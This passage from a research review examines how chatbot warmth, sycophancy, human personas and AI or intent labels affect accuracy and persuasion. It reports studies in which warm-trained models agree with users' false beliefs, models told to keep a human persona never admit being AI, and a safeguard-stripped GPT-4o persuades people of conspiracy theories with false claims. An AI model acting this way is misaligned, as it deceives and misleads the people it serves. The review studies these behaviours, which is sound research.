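The two changes add 10 and 15 accepted errors separately but 28 together, a rise of 56%, because clerks also accept a larger share of the new errors. An experiment that kept the model's answers fixed would miss most of that rise.

The calculation assumes that clerks accept the new errors as readily as the old ones. They may accept the new ones more readily if those errors tend to repeat what the clerks already believe.

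### Five models trained to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher measured how warmth affects a model's own errors. They took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly and had GPT-4o rewrite each of the chatbot's replies in a warmer style, telling it to preserve the exact meaning and factual accuracy. They then fine-tuned five models (Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o), training them further on the rewritten conversations as examples of the desired replies.

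To check that the training worked, the researchers scored how much each reply sounded like something a friend, rather than a stranger, would say. The score rose steeply over the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they compared each original model with its version after two passes.

Each model answered 500 trivia questions, 500 questions about common misconceptions and 500 medical questions in its own words, and responded to 125 prompts that test whether a model will promote conspiracy theories. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase, after adjustment for model and test, was 7.43 points. The average increase on each test was smaller than the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract,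 so that range does not describe the typical effect.

The Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives an example on a project page with the same title. Most models will confirm that coughing to prevent a heart attack is a hoax, but a warm model might begin, "Coughing is an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack".

### Sad users and mistaken users

The researchers also added a sentence to each question. In it, the user expressed a feeling or an attitude to the chatbot, or said how much was at stake. In some versions, the user also suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

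| What the user added to the question | Warm model's extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| How much was at stake | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness in the user widened the accuracy gap between the warm and original models by 60%, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. In one example, a user who felt down suggested that the Earth is flat. The original model corrected the user, while the warm one expressed sympathy and agreed.

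The warm models made about 7 points more errors even when the user suggested nothing, which accounts for most of the 11-point gap for false beliefs. The other 4 points or so come from extra sycophancy, meaning agreement with users even when they are wrong. A clerk who asks Maya "It's 30 days, isn't it?" would be exposed to both problems, and would have little reason to doubt a reply that confirmed the guess.

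Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models learn the link between warmth and inaccuracy from human writing, where people who want to seem kind often soften the truth or avoid contradicting someone. They did not test this explanation or whether people believed the warm models' errors.

### Was it the warmth or the extra training?

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so the researchers ran several controls. Warm models did about as well as the originals on school mathematics and multiple-choice general knowledge questions, and refused harmful requests about as often. The exception was Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. Most of the warm models therefore still seemed to retain the facts, but used them less reliably when answering open-ended questions. Warm replies were shorter on average, and shorter replies contained more errors, but adjusting for length only reduced the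 accuracy gap from 7.43 points to 6.99.

In the most informative control, the researchers trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. They were consistently lower than the warm models', so the conversations themselves did not cause the warm models' loss of accuracy.

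A cold style is not neutral, however, because being direct and concise may help a model answer correctly. The comparison between warm and cold versions is also less controlled for GPT-4o, because the cold version needed a lower learning rate (smaller adjustments at each step of training).

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues added the missing neutral control in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026). They trained three small models of about 8 billion parameters each on a larger set of conversations from the same source. One version of each model learned from the original replies and another from warm rewrites. The table averages their published results for trivia, misconceptions and medical questions.

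| Model | Change in accuracy, original replies | Change in accuracy, warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.3 points | −6.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B | −5.7 points | −6.3 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | −9.0 points | −5.3 points |

Across the three models, accuracy fell by about 6 points with either kind of reply. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a mismatch between the training conversations and the tests, and that warmth plays a smaller part.

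This is a serious objection for small models, and the *Nature* study can't rule it out because it did not run the cold control on Llama-8b or Mistral-Small. The objection is weaker for the larger models, which did not generally get worse with cold training. Shi and colleagues also trained their models on nearly five times as many conversations, counting repeat passes, and at twice the learning rate. This heavier training could have caused more general damage, which could hide an effect of warmth.

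Their tests were also less likely to detect such an effect. The medical and misconception questions were multiple-choice, a format in which most of the warm models in the *Nature* study showed no loss either. Their sycophancy test asked for opinions on philosophy, politics and language research, so it could not show whether a model confirms a false belief. The untrained models already sided with the user more than 93% of the time, which left little room for an increase. Settling the question would require training a large model on neutral replies and testing it in free conversation with users who are sad or mistaken.

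### Asking for warmth instead of training it

A company can also make a chatbot friendly without retraining it, by using a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues gave three of their original models a prompt with the same instructions they had used to rewrite the replies. Accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than it had after training. But when users stated false beliefs, it still fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 points for Llama-70b.

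The wording of the prompt matters a great deal. Shi and colleagues tried eight prompts on GPT-4o-mini and had the larger GPT-4o rate the empathy of its answers to counselling questions. Four of the prompts show the range of results.

| Prompt | Empathy (1 to 5) | Trivia | Misconceptions | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal, no emotional language | 3.7 | 73.2% | 82.0% | 75.6% |
| "Closest and most supportive friend" (from the *Nature* study) | 4.3 | 62.0% | 80.9% | 73.2% |
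| Emotional connection as the highest priority | 4.7 | 72.0% | 81.1% | 74.4% |
| Accuracy first, warmth second | 3.8 | 73.0% | 85.3% | 76.6% |

The prompt that produced the most empathy lowered scores by only about one point on each factual test. The friend prompt lowered the trivia score by 11 points, but part of that drop may come from the scoring, which required an exact match and could mark a chatty paraphrase wrong. Llama-3.1-8B did worse on misconceptions and medicine with both of the warmest prompts, so a prompt that barely affects one model's accuracy may reduce another's. None of these questions included a user's false belief.

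### Can a model be warm and accurate?

The five models in the *Nature* study date from 2024, and developers have since tried several ways to avoid the trade-off. Shi and colleagues built a second training set of 4,803 examples that resembled their tests. Warm training on this set lowered scores by less than one point on average across the three factual tests, but some of the examples came from the same collection as the medical test, so the models had in effect practised for it. Empathy on the counselling questions rose by only about 0.1 for two models and fell by 0.4 for the third, although other automated ratings showed more consistent gains. Honesty fell by 9 to 23 points in all three warm models when they were pressed to state falsehoods.

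The researchers also tried matching the tone to the task: direct for facts, firm for corrections, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. All three models were more honest with this approach than with uniform warmth. Llama also became less sycophantic, but still sided with the user about 90% of the time. Under this approach, an assistant like Maya, which mostly answers questions about contracts, would show very little warmth in the answers that matter.

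Another method is to reward a model for empathy during training. In one preliminary run with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised the model's counselling score from 3.6 to 3.9 but lowered its trivia accuracy from 35% to 29%.

In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) changed a model's internal activity while it was running. When they turned down sycophancy in Llama 2, a 2023 model, its sycophancy score fell from 85 to 46, but its warmth score also fell, from 61.5 to 26.5. A method that separates the two traits brought warmth back up to 43, with sycophancy at 51.5. The traits are evidently linked inside that model, but they can be partly separated.

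There is less evidence on newer commercial models. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less prone to sycophancy and hallucination (inventing false information) than Sonnet 4.6, but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are overly discouraging, dismissive or moralising. *Section 4a*, an online summary of Anthropic's assessment of another 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, lists an increase in warmth and a large fall in deceptive behaviour. Warmth and honesty can evidently improve together from one model to the next. But new models differ from their predecessors in many ways, so only a comparison of warm and neutral versions of the same model could show whether warmth still reduces accuracy.

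### Users prefer a chatbot that agrees with them

Developers also have a commercial reason to tolerate sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Science*) reports three experiments, with 2,405 US participants, on conflicts between people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

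Participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. Where the researchers compared the two kinds of AI reply directly, participants also reported 6 to 9% more trust after an endorsement and were 13% more likely to say they would come back. After the live chats, participants the chatbot had endorsed felt more in the right and were less willing to apologise or make amends. The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so some of the preference may be a dislike of criticism.

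A company that trains its models on user ratings, or judges them by how often people return, could therefore unintentionally make them more sycophantic. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT's personality in 2025 after concerns that it was sycophantic.

Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the replies in one experiment. A warm, human-like style did not significantly change participants' judgments of the conflict, ratings of quality or willingness to return. If that holds more widely, a company that trained its chatbot to contradict users in a friendly voice would still lose some of the approval that comes from agreeing with them. Warning users without changing the model is unlikely to be enough. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that such warnings lowered trust without reliably reducing the chatbot's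 influence.

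## When people believe the AI is a person

Nearly all the personas discussed so far belonged to openly artificial systems. The clerk knows that Maya is software, however friendly she is. But a persona can also hide that a system is an AI, and people then learn far more from a notice disclosing it than they would if they already knew they were using a chatbot.

It takes little effort to make a model hide that it is an AI. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of AI in romance scams, tested three commercial models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7) that were told to keep up a human persona. Each model was given five questions and challenges, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. No model admitted to being an AI in any of the 300 attempts. Newer models may answer differently, but a user who asks can't count on a true answer.

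### Sales calls and a cooperation game

The best-known early result comes from telephone sales. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a structured sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. They were customers of a financial services company, according to the publisher's press release, *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (INFORMS, 2019). Some customers called by the chatbot never learned that it was one. Others learned this before the conversation, after it, or only after they had bought something.

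When customers weren't told it was a chatbot, the chatbot sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling customers before the conversation cut the purchase rate by about 80%. By a rough calculation from these figures, the disclosed chatbot sold about as well as an inexperienced worker.

Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt, had shorter calls, and thought the chatbot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Luo and colleagues found that hang-ups did not fully explain the drop in sales, which was smaller when the disclosure came late or the customer had used AI before. But late disclosure is an odd remedy, because a notice given after the purchase can't affect the decision to buy.

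Sales can fall even if customers believe the chatbot just as much. Suppose that 100 customers hear a chatbot quote an interest rate, and 60 of them believe the figure whether or not they know the caller is a chatbot. If 20 of those 60 buy when they think the caller is a person, and only four buy when they know it is a machine, sales fall by 80% while belief stays the same. In the real experiment, customers' low opinion of the chatbot's knowledge suggests that some doubted what it told them. But the researchers measured purchases, and buying a financial product is not in itself a mistake.

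Disclosure also puts people off much more in some settings than in others. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2025) had a voice chatbot call 11,000 truck drivers for a Chinese freight platform. Drivers were about 11% less likely to respond when the chatbot disclosed its identity at the start of the call. Interjections and filler words made them more than 5% more likely to respond and about 10% more likely to say they would accept an order, and still helped when the chatbot disclosed its identity. Drivers have a reason to hear about a job whoever is calling, which may be why they minded a machine less than the sales customers did.

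AI callers are also not always as good as skilled humans. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied calls to people who were late with loan repayments and found AI callers substantially less effective than human callers. Borrowers first called by an AI were still slightly behind on repayment a year later. The researchers suggest a promise made to an AI may feel less binding. They did not compare disclosed with undisclosed AI, so some of the gap may come from how the AI conducted the calls.

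Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, tested the effect of what a partner is separately from the effect of what people think it is. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, the game of cooperation and betrayal that Scott-Sharoni also used. About half played with a bot and the rest with another person. In each group, the researchers told about half the players the truth about their partner and lied to the others.

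The bot used a learning algorithm that rewarded cooperation, tentatively forgave lapses and punished prolonged betrayal. People who played with the bot cooperated 46% of the time, compared with 41% for people who played with a human. But players who thought their partner was a bot cooperated about ten percentage points less than those who thought it was human, whether or not they were right. The bot drew more cooperation than real people did only when players believed it was human.

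In the first round, the players' choices hardly depended on what they had heard about their partner. The gap appeared in the second round and lasted to the end, so the prejudice persisted despite long experience with a cooperative bot. The researchers also told another 190 players that people do better when they treat the bot like a human. Those players cooperated no more than the others who knew they faced a bot.

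Part of the lasting gap may come from the bot's moves. Its algorithm lowered its expectations when players betrayed it, which made it less likely to try for mutual cooperation. A small initial prejudice could therefore grow as each side reacted to the other. The players exchanged only moves, so they had no claims to believe or check.

### Feeling less heard

The label on a message can also change how people feel about it. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, varied the real source of a reply and its labeled source independently, so some of the labels were false. Replies from AI made people feel more heard than replies from humans, and the AI was better at detecting their emotions. But people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI.

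When the labels were truthful, the two effects roughly cancelled out. According to a summary in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, people who knew the real source felt equally heard by the AI and by humans. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes a later experiment that also found a penalty for the AI label. Every reply came from an AI, and the labels were random. Participants rated the replies labelled as human more empathetic, but those ratings were lower the more they suspected that the supposed human had used AI to edit the replies.

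Someone can feel less heard by a reply and still accept everything in it, so ratings of reliability are closer to belief. Labeling advice as an AI's can lower those ratings too. In the first study of *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), 1,050 participants rated medical advice that they thought came from a human, an AI, or a human working with an AI. They rated the human's advice as more reliable and more empathetic than the AI's, both by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. They rated advice from a human with an AI no higher than advice from the AI alone, and found all three equally easy to understand.

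These were still ratings, and Pak and colleagues' experiment with a polite chatbot showed that people don't always act on their ratings. An experiment has to measure a belief before and after the conversation to find out whether a presumed identity affects it.

### The same arguments from an AI and from an "expert"

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) studied 955 people in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that most experts would reject. They rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 before and after a two-round chat with GPT-4o, which tried to change their mind with facts and evidence. Half the participants thought they were chatting with an AI and half with an "expert". GPT-4o wrote in a neutral style for some participants and a human-like style for others.

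Confidence fell by an average of 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. Earlier experiments had found that an AI could talk people out of conspiracy theories, possibly because people regard a machine as impartial and can back down in front of it without embarrassment. If that were the main reason, the chats should have worked less well when participants thought they were talking to an expert. They did not, which suggests that the arguments mainly persuaded people.

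The evidence that label and style make no difference is decent, but it doesn't rule out a small effect of the label. Boissin and colleagues report a Bayes factor of about 518,000 in favour of a model that ignores both. A Bayes factor measures how much better one model predicts the data than another, and it increases with each useless term removed. This model leaves out six terms (label, style and their various combinations). Spread evenly over the six, the Bayes factor comes to about nine to one for each.

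The deception was also incomplete. The researchers never told anyone outright that the expert was human. In comments at the end of the study, 45% of the expert group clearly took the expert for a person, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result. A slightly larger share of the expert group dropped out (48%, against 43%), but the result also held when the researchers assumed that none of the dropouts would have changed their belief.

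Two similar experiments did find that identity matters. *Artificial Influence?* (2025) studied 1,690 Americans who held at least one false or unsupported belief. Those in the treatment groups talked with ChatGPT, which was described as ChatGPT, an expert on the topic, or a fellow survey respondent who disagreed with them. Participants' certainty in their belief fell under all three descriptions. It fell significantly more with the expert description than with the fellow respondent description, but not significantly more with the ChatGPT description. Presenting ChatGPT as a fellow respondent therefore gave it no clear advantage over identifying it as an AI, though presenting it as an expert may have.

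*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect of identity. Its 554 participants had negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory. Some debated the theory with Claude Sonnet 4, labelled as an AI. Others debated it with the same model but thought it was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The researchers made this convincing by using backstories, delays and occasional spelling mistakes, and by running the study only during office hours. A control group chatted with the model about the fire department.

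Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 13 points with the human label and by 7 with the AI label. The researchers had predicted the reverse, because they expected people to find a machine less threatening and more neutral. Participants instead rated the supposed human as less threatening and more neutral. These results count against the machine heuristic.

The comparison has a weakness, however. Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a person, about a third of the human-label group. People who see through a deception may also be harder to persuade, and equally sceptical people in the AI-label group stayed in. The table gives a rough estimate, based on the published averages and group sizes, of how the result would change if the 87 had been included.

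| Assumption about the 87 doubters | Average fall, human label | Advantage over the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as published | 12.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Moved as much as the AI-label group | 11.0 points | 4.0 points |
| Did not change their minds at all | 8.8 points | 1.7 points |

The advantage would disappear only if the doubters had become about 5 points more confident in their conspiracy theories. So the human label probably helped, but by less than the published figure.

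Ballot and colleagues suggest that the label mattered in their experiment, but not in Boissin and colleagues', because health is more personal than most conspiracy theories and because people had grown warier of chatbots by the time Ballot's team collected its data. Their deception was also more elaborate than Boissin and colleagues', which relied on the single word "expert". Even in Ballot and colleagues' experiment, the AI-labelled chatbot had more than half the effect of the "human" one, relative to the control group. Arguments seem to account for much of the persuasion in these conversations, while the effect of the speaker's identity ranges from undetectable to several points.

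### Would the same hold for false claims?

In all three experiments, the AI was correcting people. If persuasion depends on sound arguments, an AI should be less persuasive when it argues for something false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* with people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. In the first of four studies, 1,092 participants discussed their theory with a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. It argued against the theory with some participants and for it with others.

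The AI lowered belief in a theory by 12.1 points when it argued against it and raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for it. The difference in size between these effects is well within chance. An automated fact-check rated about a quarter of the AI's claims in favour of the theories as false, yet participants rated its arguments as stronger when it promoted a theory than when it debunked one. People cannot easily check facts during a conversation, so a confidently stated false claim can persuade them as well as real evidence.

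Many of the misleading conversations relied on true statements, selected or arranged to suggest a false conclusion. Even when the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by 4.6 points when it argued for the theory, while debunking lowered belief by 11.0. In the fourth study, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to, but GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions and lowered belief by 14.

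Costello and colleagues' result shows that Boissin and colleagues' finding should not reassure us about AI errors. If people respond to whatever looks like evidence, they will also respond to evidence that an AI has made up. The result doesn't show whether a human identity makes false claims more persuasive, because Costello and colleagues did not vary who participants thought they were talking to.

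An AI label might matter for false claims even if it makes no difference to corrections. Suppose that 20 in 100 people check a claim when they think a person made it, and 40 do when they know it came from an AI. If the claim is true, the extra checks confirm it and nobody's belief changes. If it is false and every check exposes the error, 20 fewer people believe it when it is labeled. An experiment that used only accurate corrections would find no effect of the label and miss this benefit. None of these conversation experiments measured whether people check more when they learn that a speaker is an AI.

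### A misleading article by "Alex Kennedy"

The closest test of false claims under a human name used an article instead of a conversation. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, had ChatGPT write misleading articles in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners eventually benefit everyone. In the second of their two experiments, the article cited invented experts and statistics, including a professor who had supposedly found a 30% increase in innovation. The byline was "Alex Kennedy" for some participants and "ChatGPT" for others, and the instructions named the author twice more in bold.

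Afterwards, participants rated their agreement with seven statements about the theory. Those who had read the misleading article agreed more than those who had read a harmless one, whichever byline it had. With about 100 people per group, the difference in agreement between the two bylines was not significant in either experiment (p = .16 and p = .20).

In both comparisons, though, people agreed slightly more when the byline was ChatGPT. A rough pooling of the published tests puts the gap at about 0.2 standard deviations, with a 95% range from almost zero to 0.4. So a human name did not make these false claims more persuasive, and it may have made them slightly less so. Ballot and colleagues found the reverse for corrections.

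The two results may be compatible. Alex Kennedy was only a name, with no profession or backstory, and didn't reply to the reader's objections, whereas the supposed journalist replied for three rounds. Agreement with tax cuts also depends partly on political values, so it measures deference to errors less clearly than acceptance of a wrong payment date would. If the clerk mistook Maya for a colleague in another office, the case would be closer to that of the journalist than to that of the Alex Kennedy byline.

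A few newer studies do use live deception, but for other purposes. In *Who are you?* (2026), an AI imitated a particular person in a chat game, and the other players learned only afterwards that it was an AI. The study tested how convincingly the AI could pass for that person, not whether players believed its factual claims.

No experiment seems to have tested yet whether a chatbot that tells people falsehoods in conversation influences them more when it passes for a human than when it is labeled as an AI. Ethics may be one obstacle, because researchers would have to deceive participants about both the speaker and the facts. Existing studies offer safeguards for both deceptions. Ballot and colleagues instructed their model to admit to being an AI if anyone asked. Costello and colleagues followed each misleading conversation with a correction, after which participants in their first study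 believed the conspiracy theory less than they had at the start.

Such an experiment would need four groups, with true and false claims each coming from a supposed human and from an acknowledged AI. In Ballot and colleagues' experiment, the human label's advantage was about 0.3 standard deviations. Researchers would need roughly 350 people per group, or 1,400 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size between the label's effects on true and false claims.

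## What happens when a chatbot is labelled as AI

Most chatbots, like Maya, are openly artificial, so telling users that they are dealing with an AI (an identity disclosure) gives them little new information. Researchers have tested identity disclosures in three large experiments. One also tested an intent disclosure, which tells users what the system's operator has instructed it to achieve.

### A persuasive chatbot with and without a label

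Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) compared the two kinds of notice in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They modelled their label on an EU rule requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI, and ran the experiment in the last week of July 2026, days before the rule took effect.

Each of 1,500 UK adults chatted with an AI about one of 60 policies. The researchers presented the chat as outreach from a campaign that supported the policy. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra and had hidden instructions to persuade participants with facts, evidence and expert opinions, without revealing that goal. Participants answered the same three questions about the policy before and after the chat, and their answers gave a score from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour).

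A label can reduce a chatbot's influence only if the chatbot is persuasive to begin with, so the researchers chose policies and instructions that had worked well in an earlier persuasion study. The chatbot was the same for everyone, and its server received no information about which notice a participant had seen.

| Group | What participants saw | Average rise in support |
|---|---|---|
| No label (509 people) | An ordinary chat window | 12.6 points |
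| AI label (494) | A card before the chat and a banner during it, both identifying the chatbot as an AI | 13.1 points |
| AI label and intent (497) | The same card, plus the position the chatbot would argue for, its actual instructions and its orders to hide its aim; the banner also mentioned the aim | 6.3 points |

Everyone talked to the persuasive chatbot, so part of each rise may come from answering the same questions twice. The experiment was designed to compare the groups, and this doesn't affect that comparison.

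### Why the AI label changed nothing

The raw figures differ by half a point, but the group with the AI label happened to start with lower support (49.6 compared with 51.3), and people who started lower tended to rise more. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated the label's effect at 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08.

The researchers decided in advance to treat any effect smaller than 3.7 points in either direction as negligible. The whole interval lies within those bounds, so the result passes the equivalence test. The bounds are fairly generous, because even a label that removed a quarter of the chatbot's influence would have counted as negligible. But the interval is narrower and rules out a reduction of more than about two points, or a sixth of the chatbot's influence.

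Participants noticed the label. They had to spend at least ten seconds on the card, and 97.8% of them remembered the label afterwards. But nearly everyone in the group without a label also knew they were talking to an AI. When asked, 98% said so, and 29.5% wrongly remembered seeing a label.

That leaves about 2% of people who could have learned from the label that the chatbot was an AI. Even if the label had stopped the chatbot from persuading any of them, the average rise would have fallen by only a quarter of a point. There is also no sign that the label reminded people to be careful. It didn't make participants more aware that someone was trying to persuade them, and they found the chatbot about as warm and as manipulative as the group without a label did.

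### When readers don't know who wrote a message

A label might have more effect where people can't already tell that an AI is involved. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested this with written messages in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans a short argument for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the arguments in June 2024, and the researchers corrected its factual errors by hand. Some participants read that the text came from "an expert AI model", some read that it came from a human policy expert, and some saw no label.

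Without a label, 31% of readers thought an AI had written the message, 39% thought a person had, and the rest were unsure. With the AI label, 94.6% believed it came from an AI. The label therefore changed most readers' beliefs about who wrote the message, unlike the label in the chatbot experiment.

Readers learned something new from the AI label, but it didn't change how much the messages persuaded them. Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average. The AI label made a difference of 0.11 points compared with no label (95% range −1.73 to 1.96) and −1.04 points compared with the human label (−2.89 to 0.80). Readers also judged the messages equally accurate and were equally willing to share them, whichever label they saw.

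Two further analyses hint at a small penalty for the AI label. In one, which left out people who did not believe their label, messages labelled as AI persuaded people 1.82 points less than those labelled as human (p = .063). But this removed 57 people from the human-label group and only 29 from the AI-label group, and leaving out doubters can skew the comparison, as in Ballot and colleagues' experiment.

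The AI label also seemed to put off older readers more than younger ones, which was the only clear result among five characteristics the researchers tested. Because this result compares the AI label with the human one, it doesn't show that older people would resist an AI's message better if a law required a label. Without that law, the message would usually have no label.

The wording of the label may matter too. "An expert AI model" sounds more impressive than "AI-generated", and the word "expert" may have offset any distrust of AI.

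*Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels do reduce belief when the content is an image. In two experiments, labelling a post lowered people's belief in the claims its AI-generated image implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. One reason may be that knowing how a realistic picture was made bears directly on whether it is true. A photograph of a flooded airport is no longer evidence of a flood if an AI generated it, but an AI's written claim that 30% of firms grew last year may still be right.

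Results for text are less consistent. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) report in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* that labels lowered people's ratings of accuracy but otherwise had limited effects. The Debrief, a news site, describes a study in which disclosing the use of AI made correct information seem less credible and misinformation seem more credible. If that pattern held for chatbots, a label would make people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is a single surprising finding about how credible a text seems, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

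### Warnings about a chatbot that flatters

The third large experiment is the trial of warning labels by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic chatbot. It ran on GPT-4o, with instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. Some participants saw no label. The others saw one of three banners above the chat for the whole conversation:

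- The basic label read "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The sycophancy warning added that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong.
- The harm warning also mentioned negative effects on people's relationships and well-being.

The table shows each banner's effect compared with no label, in standard deviations, with 95% ranges for the two measures of influence. A banner that protected users would make them less sure they were right and more willing to repair the conflict, for example by apologising.

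| Banner | Trust in the chatbot's performance | Belief that one was right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic AI label | No significant change | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | +0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Sycophancy warning | −0.11 | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | +0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| Harm warning | −0.11 | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The basic label had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The stronger warnings lowered trust, including trust in the chatbot's morals (by 0.18 and 0.16), and made people less inclined to use it again. They did not significantly change how participants saw their own conflict.

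Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such warnings lower trust but not influence. This is plausible, but their results support it only weakly, because the effects on the two were almost the same size. The stronger warnings reduced trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations, which was significant, and reduced people's belief that they were right by 0.08 and 0.09, which was not.

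The researchers had also decided in advance to call an effect negligible only if the 95% range excluded an improvement of 0.15 or more. Of the six results for influence, two clearly meet this standard, those of the basic label and the harm warning for willingness to repair the conflict. The basic label's result for people's belief that they were right falls on the limit. The other three do not rule out a small benefit from the stronger warnings, though a large one is very unlikely.

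The researchers suggest that sycophancy may work by making people feel understood and cared for. None of the warnings reduced that feeling, even when participants rated the chatbot as less trustworthy.

### Why the intent notice halved persuasion

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's intent notice had a much larger effect. It cut the chatbot's influence by 6.8 points, or 0.25 standard deviations, compared with the AI label alone (95% range 4.4 to 9.3 points).

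Participants who saw the notice were more aware that someone was trying to persuade them, looked harder for flaws in the arguments and rated the chat as more manipulative. They also seem to have argued back. A search for phrases such as "I disagree" and "not convinced" matched 15.5% of their chats, compared with 7.5% in the group with only the AI label. They didn't get noticeably angrier or leave early, and on average they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice.

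This fits an older theory in marketing research that people resist persuasion when they recognise it as persuasion. People can recognise an advert at a glance, but they may not notice that an informative chatbot is trying to persuade them if it hides its aim. On this theory, the AI label failed because it gave people no information about the purpose behind the chatbot.

Some of the drop might be in what people reported rather than in what they believed. Someone who has just read that a chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion" may not want to admit that it did. The experiment can't distinguish this reluctance from real resistance, but the open disagreement in the chats suggests that at least some of the resistance was real.

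The notice also combined several pieces of information, and the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Participants learned the chatbot's goal, how it would argue, and that it had been instructed to conceal that goal. The concealment may have bothered them most. An honest campaign that didn't instruct its chatbot to conceal its goal could post a much milder notice, which might have a smaller effect.

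It is also unclear why this notice had a much larger effect than the warnings about sycophancy, because the two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. One possible reason is that the notice named the exact position the chatbot would defend, so participants knew which arguments to watch for, whereas the sycophancy warnings mentioned only something that the chatbot "may" do. People may also find it easier to doubt an argument for a tax than to doubt praise for their own behaviour.

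### What an intent notice can't do

A company or campaign willing to give its chatbot secret instructions might also describe them falsely in an intent notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such notices should be binding and open to audit.

They also expect the effect to weaken with repetition. Their participants saw the notice once, for one conversation, and 79% remembered it correctly at the end. Someone who sees a similar notice every day may stop reading it.

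Another drawback is that the notice may weaken accurate arguments as much as misleading ones. Suppose a health agency's chatbot persuades 12 people in 100 to get a vaccination they need, and a shop's chatbot persuades 12 in 100 to buy a useless supplement. Notices that halve the influence of both chatbots would prevent six useless purchases and six needed vaccinations. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not compare true and false arguments, so their study doesn't show whether people resisted the false ones more.

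The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes experiments by Ji and Zhang on texts that correct health misinformation. Merely labelling these corrections as written by an AI made them less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this effect.

Organisations that disclose their intentions may also harm their reputation. In the UK experiment, people who saw the intent notice found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. A campaign with good arguments might therefore avoid using a chatbot, or not be candid about it.

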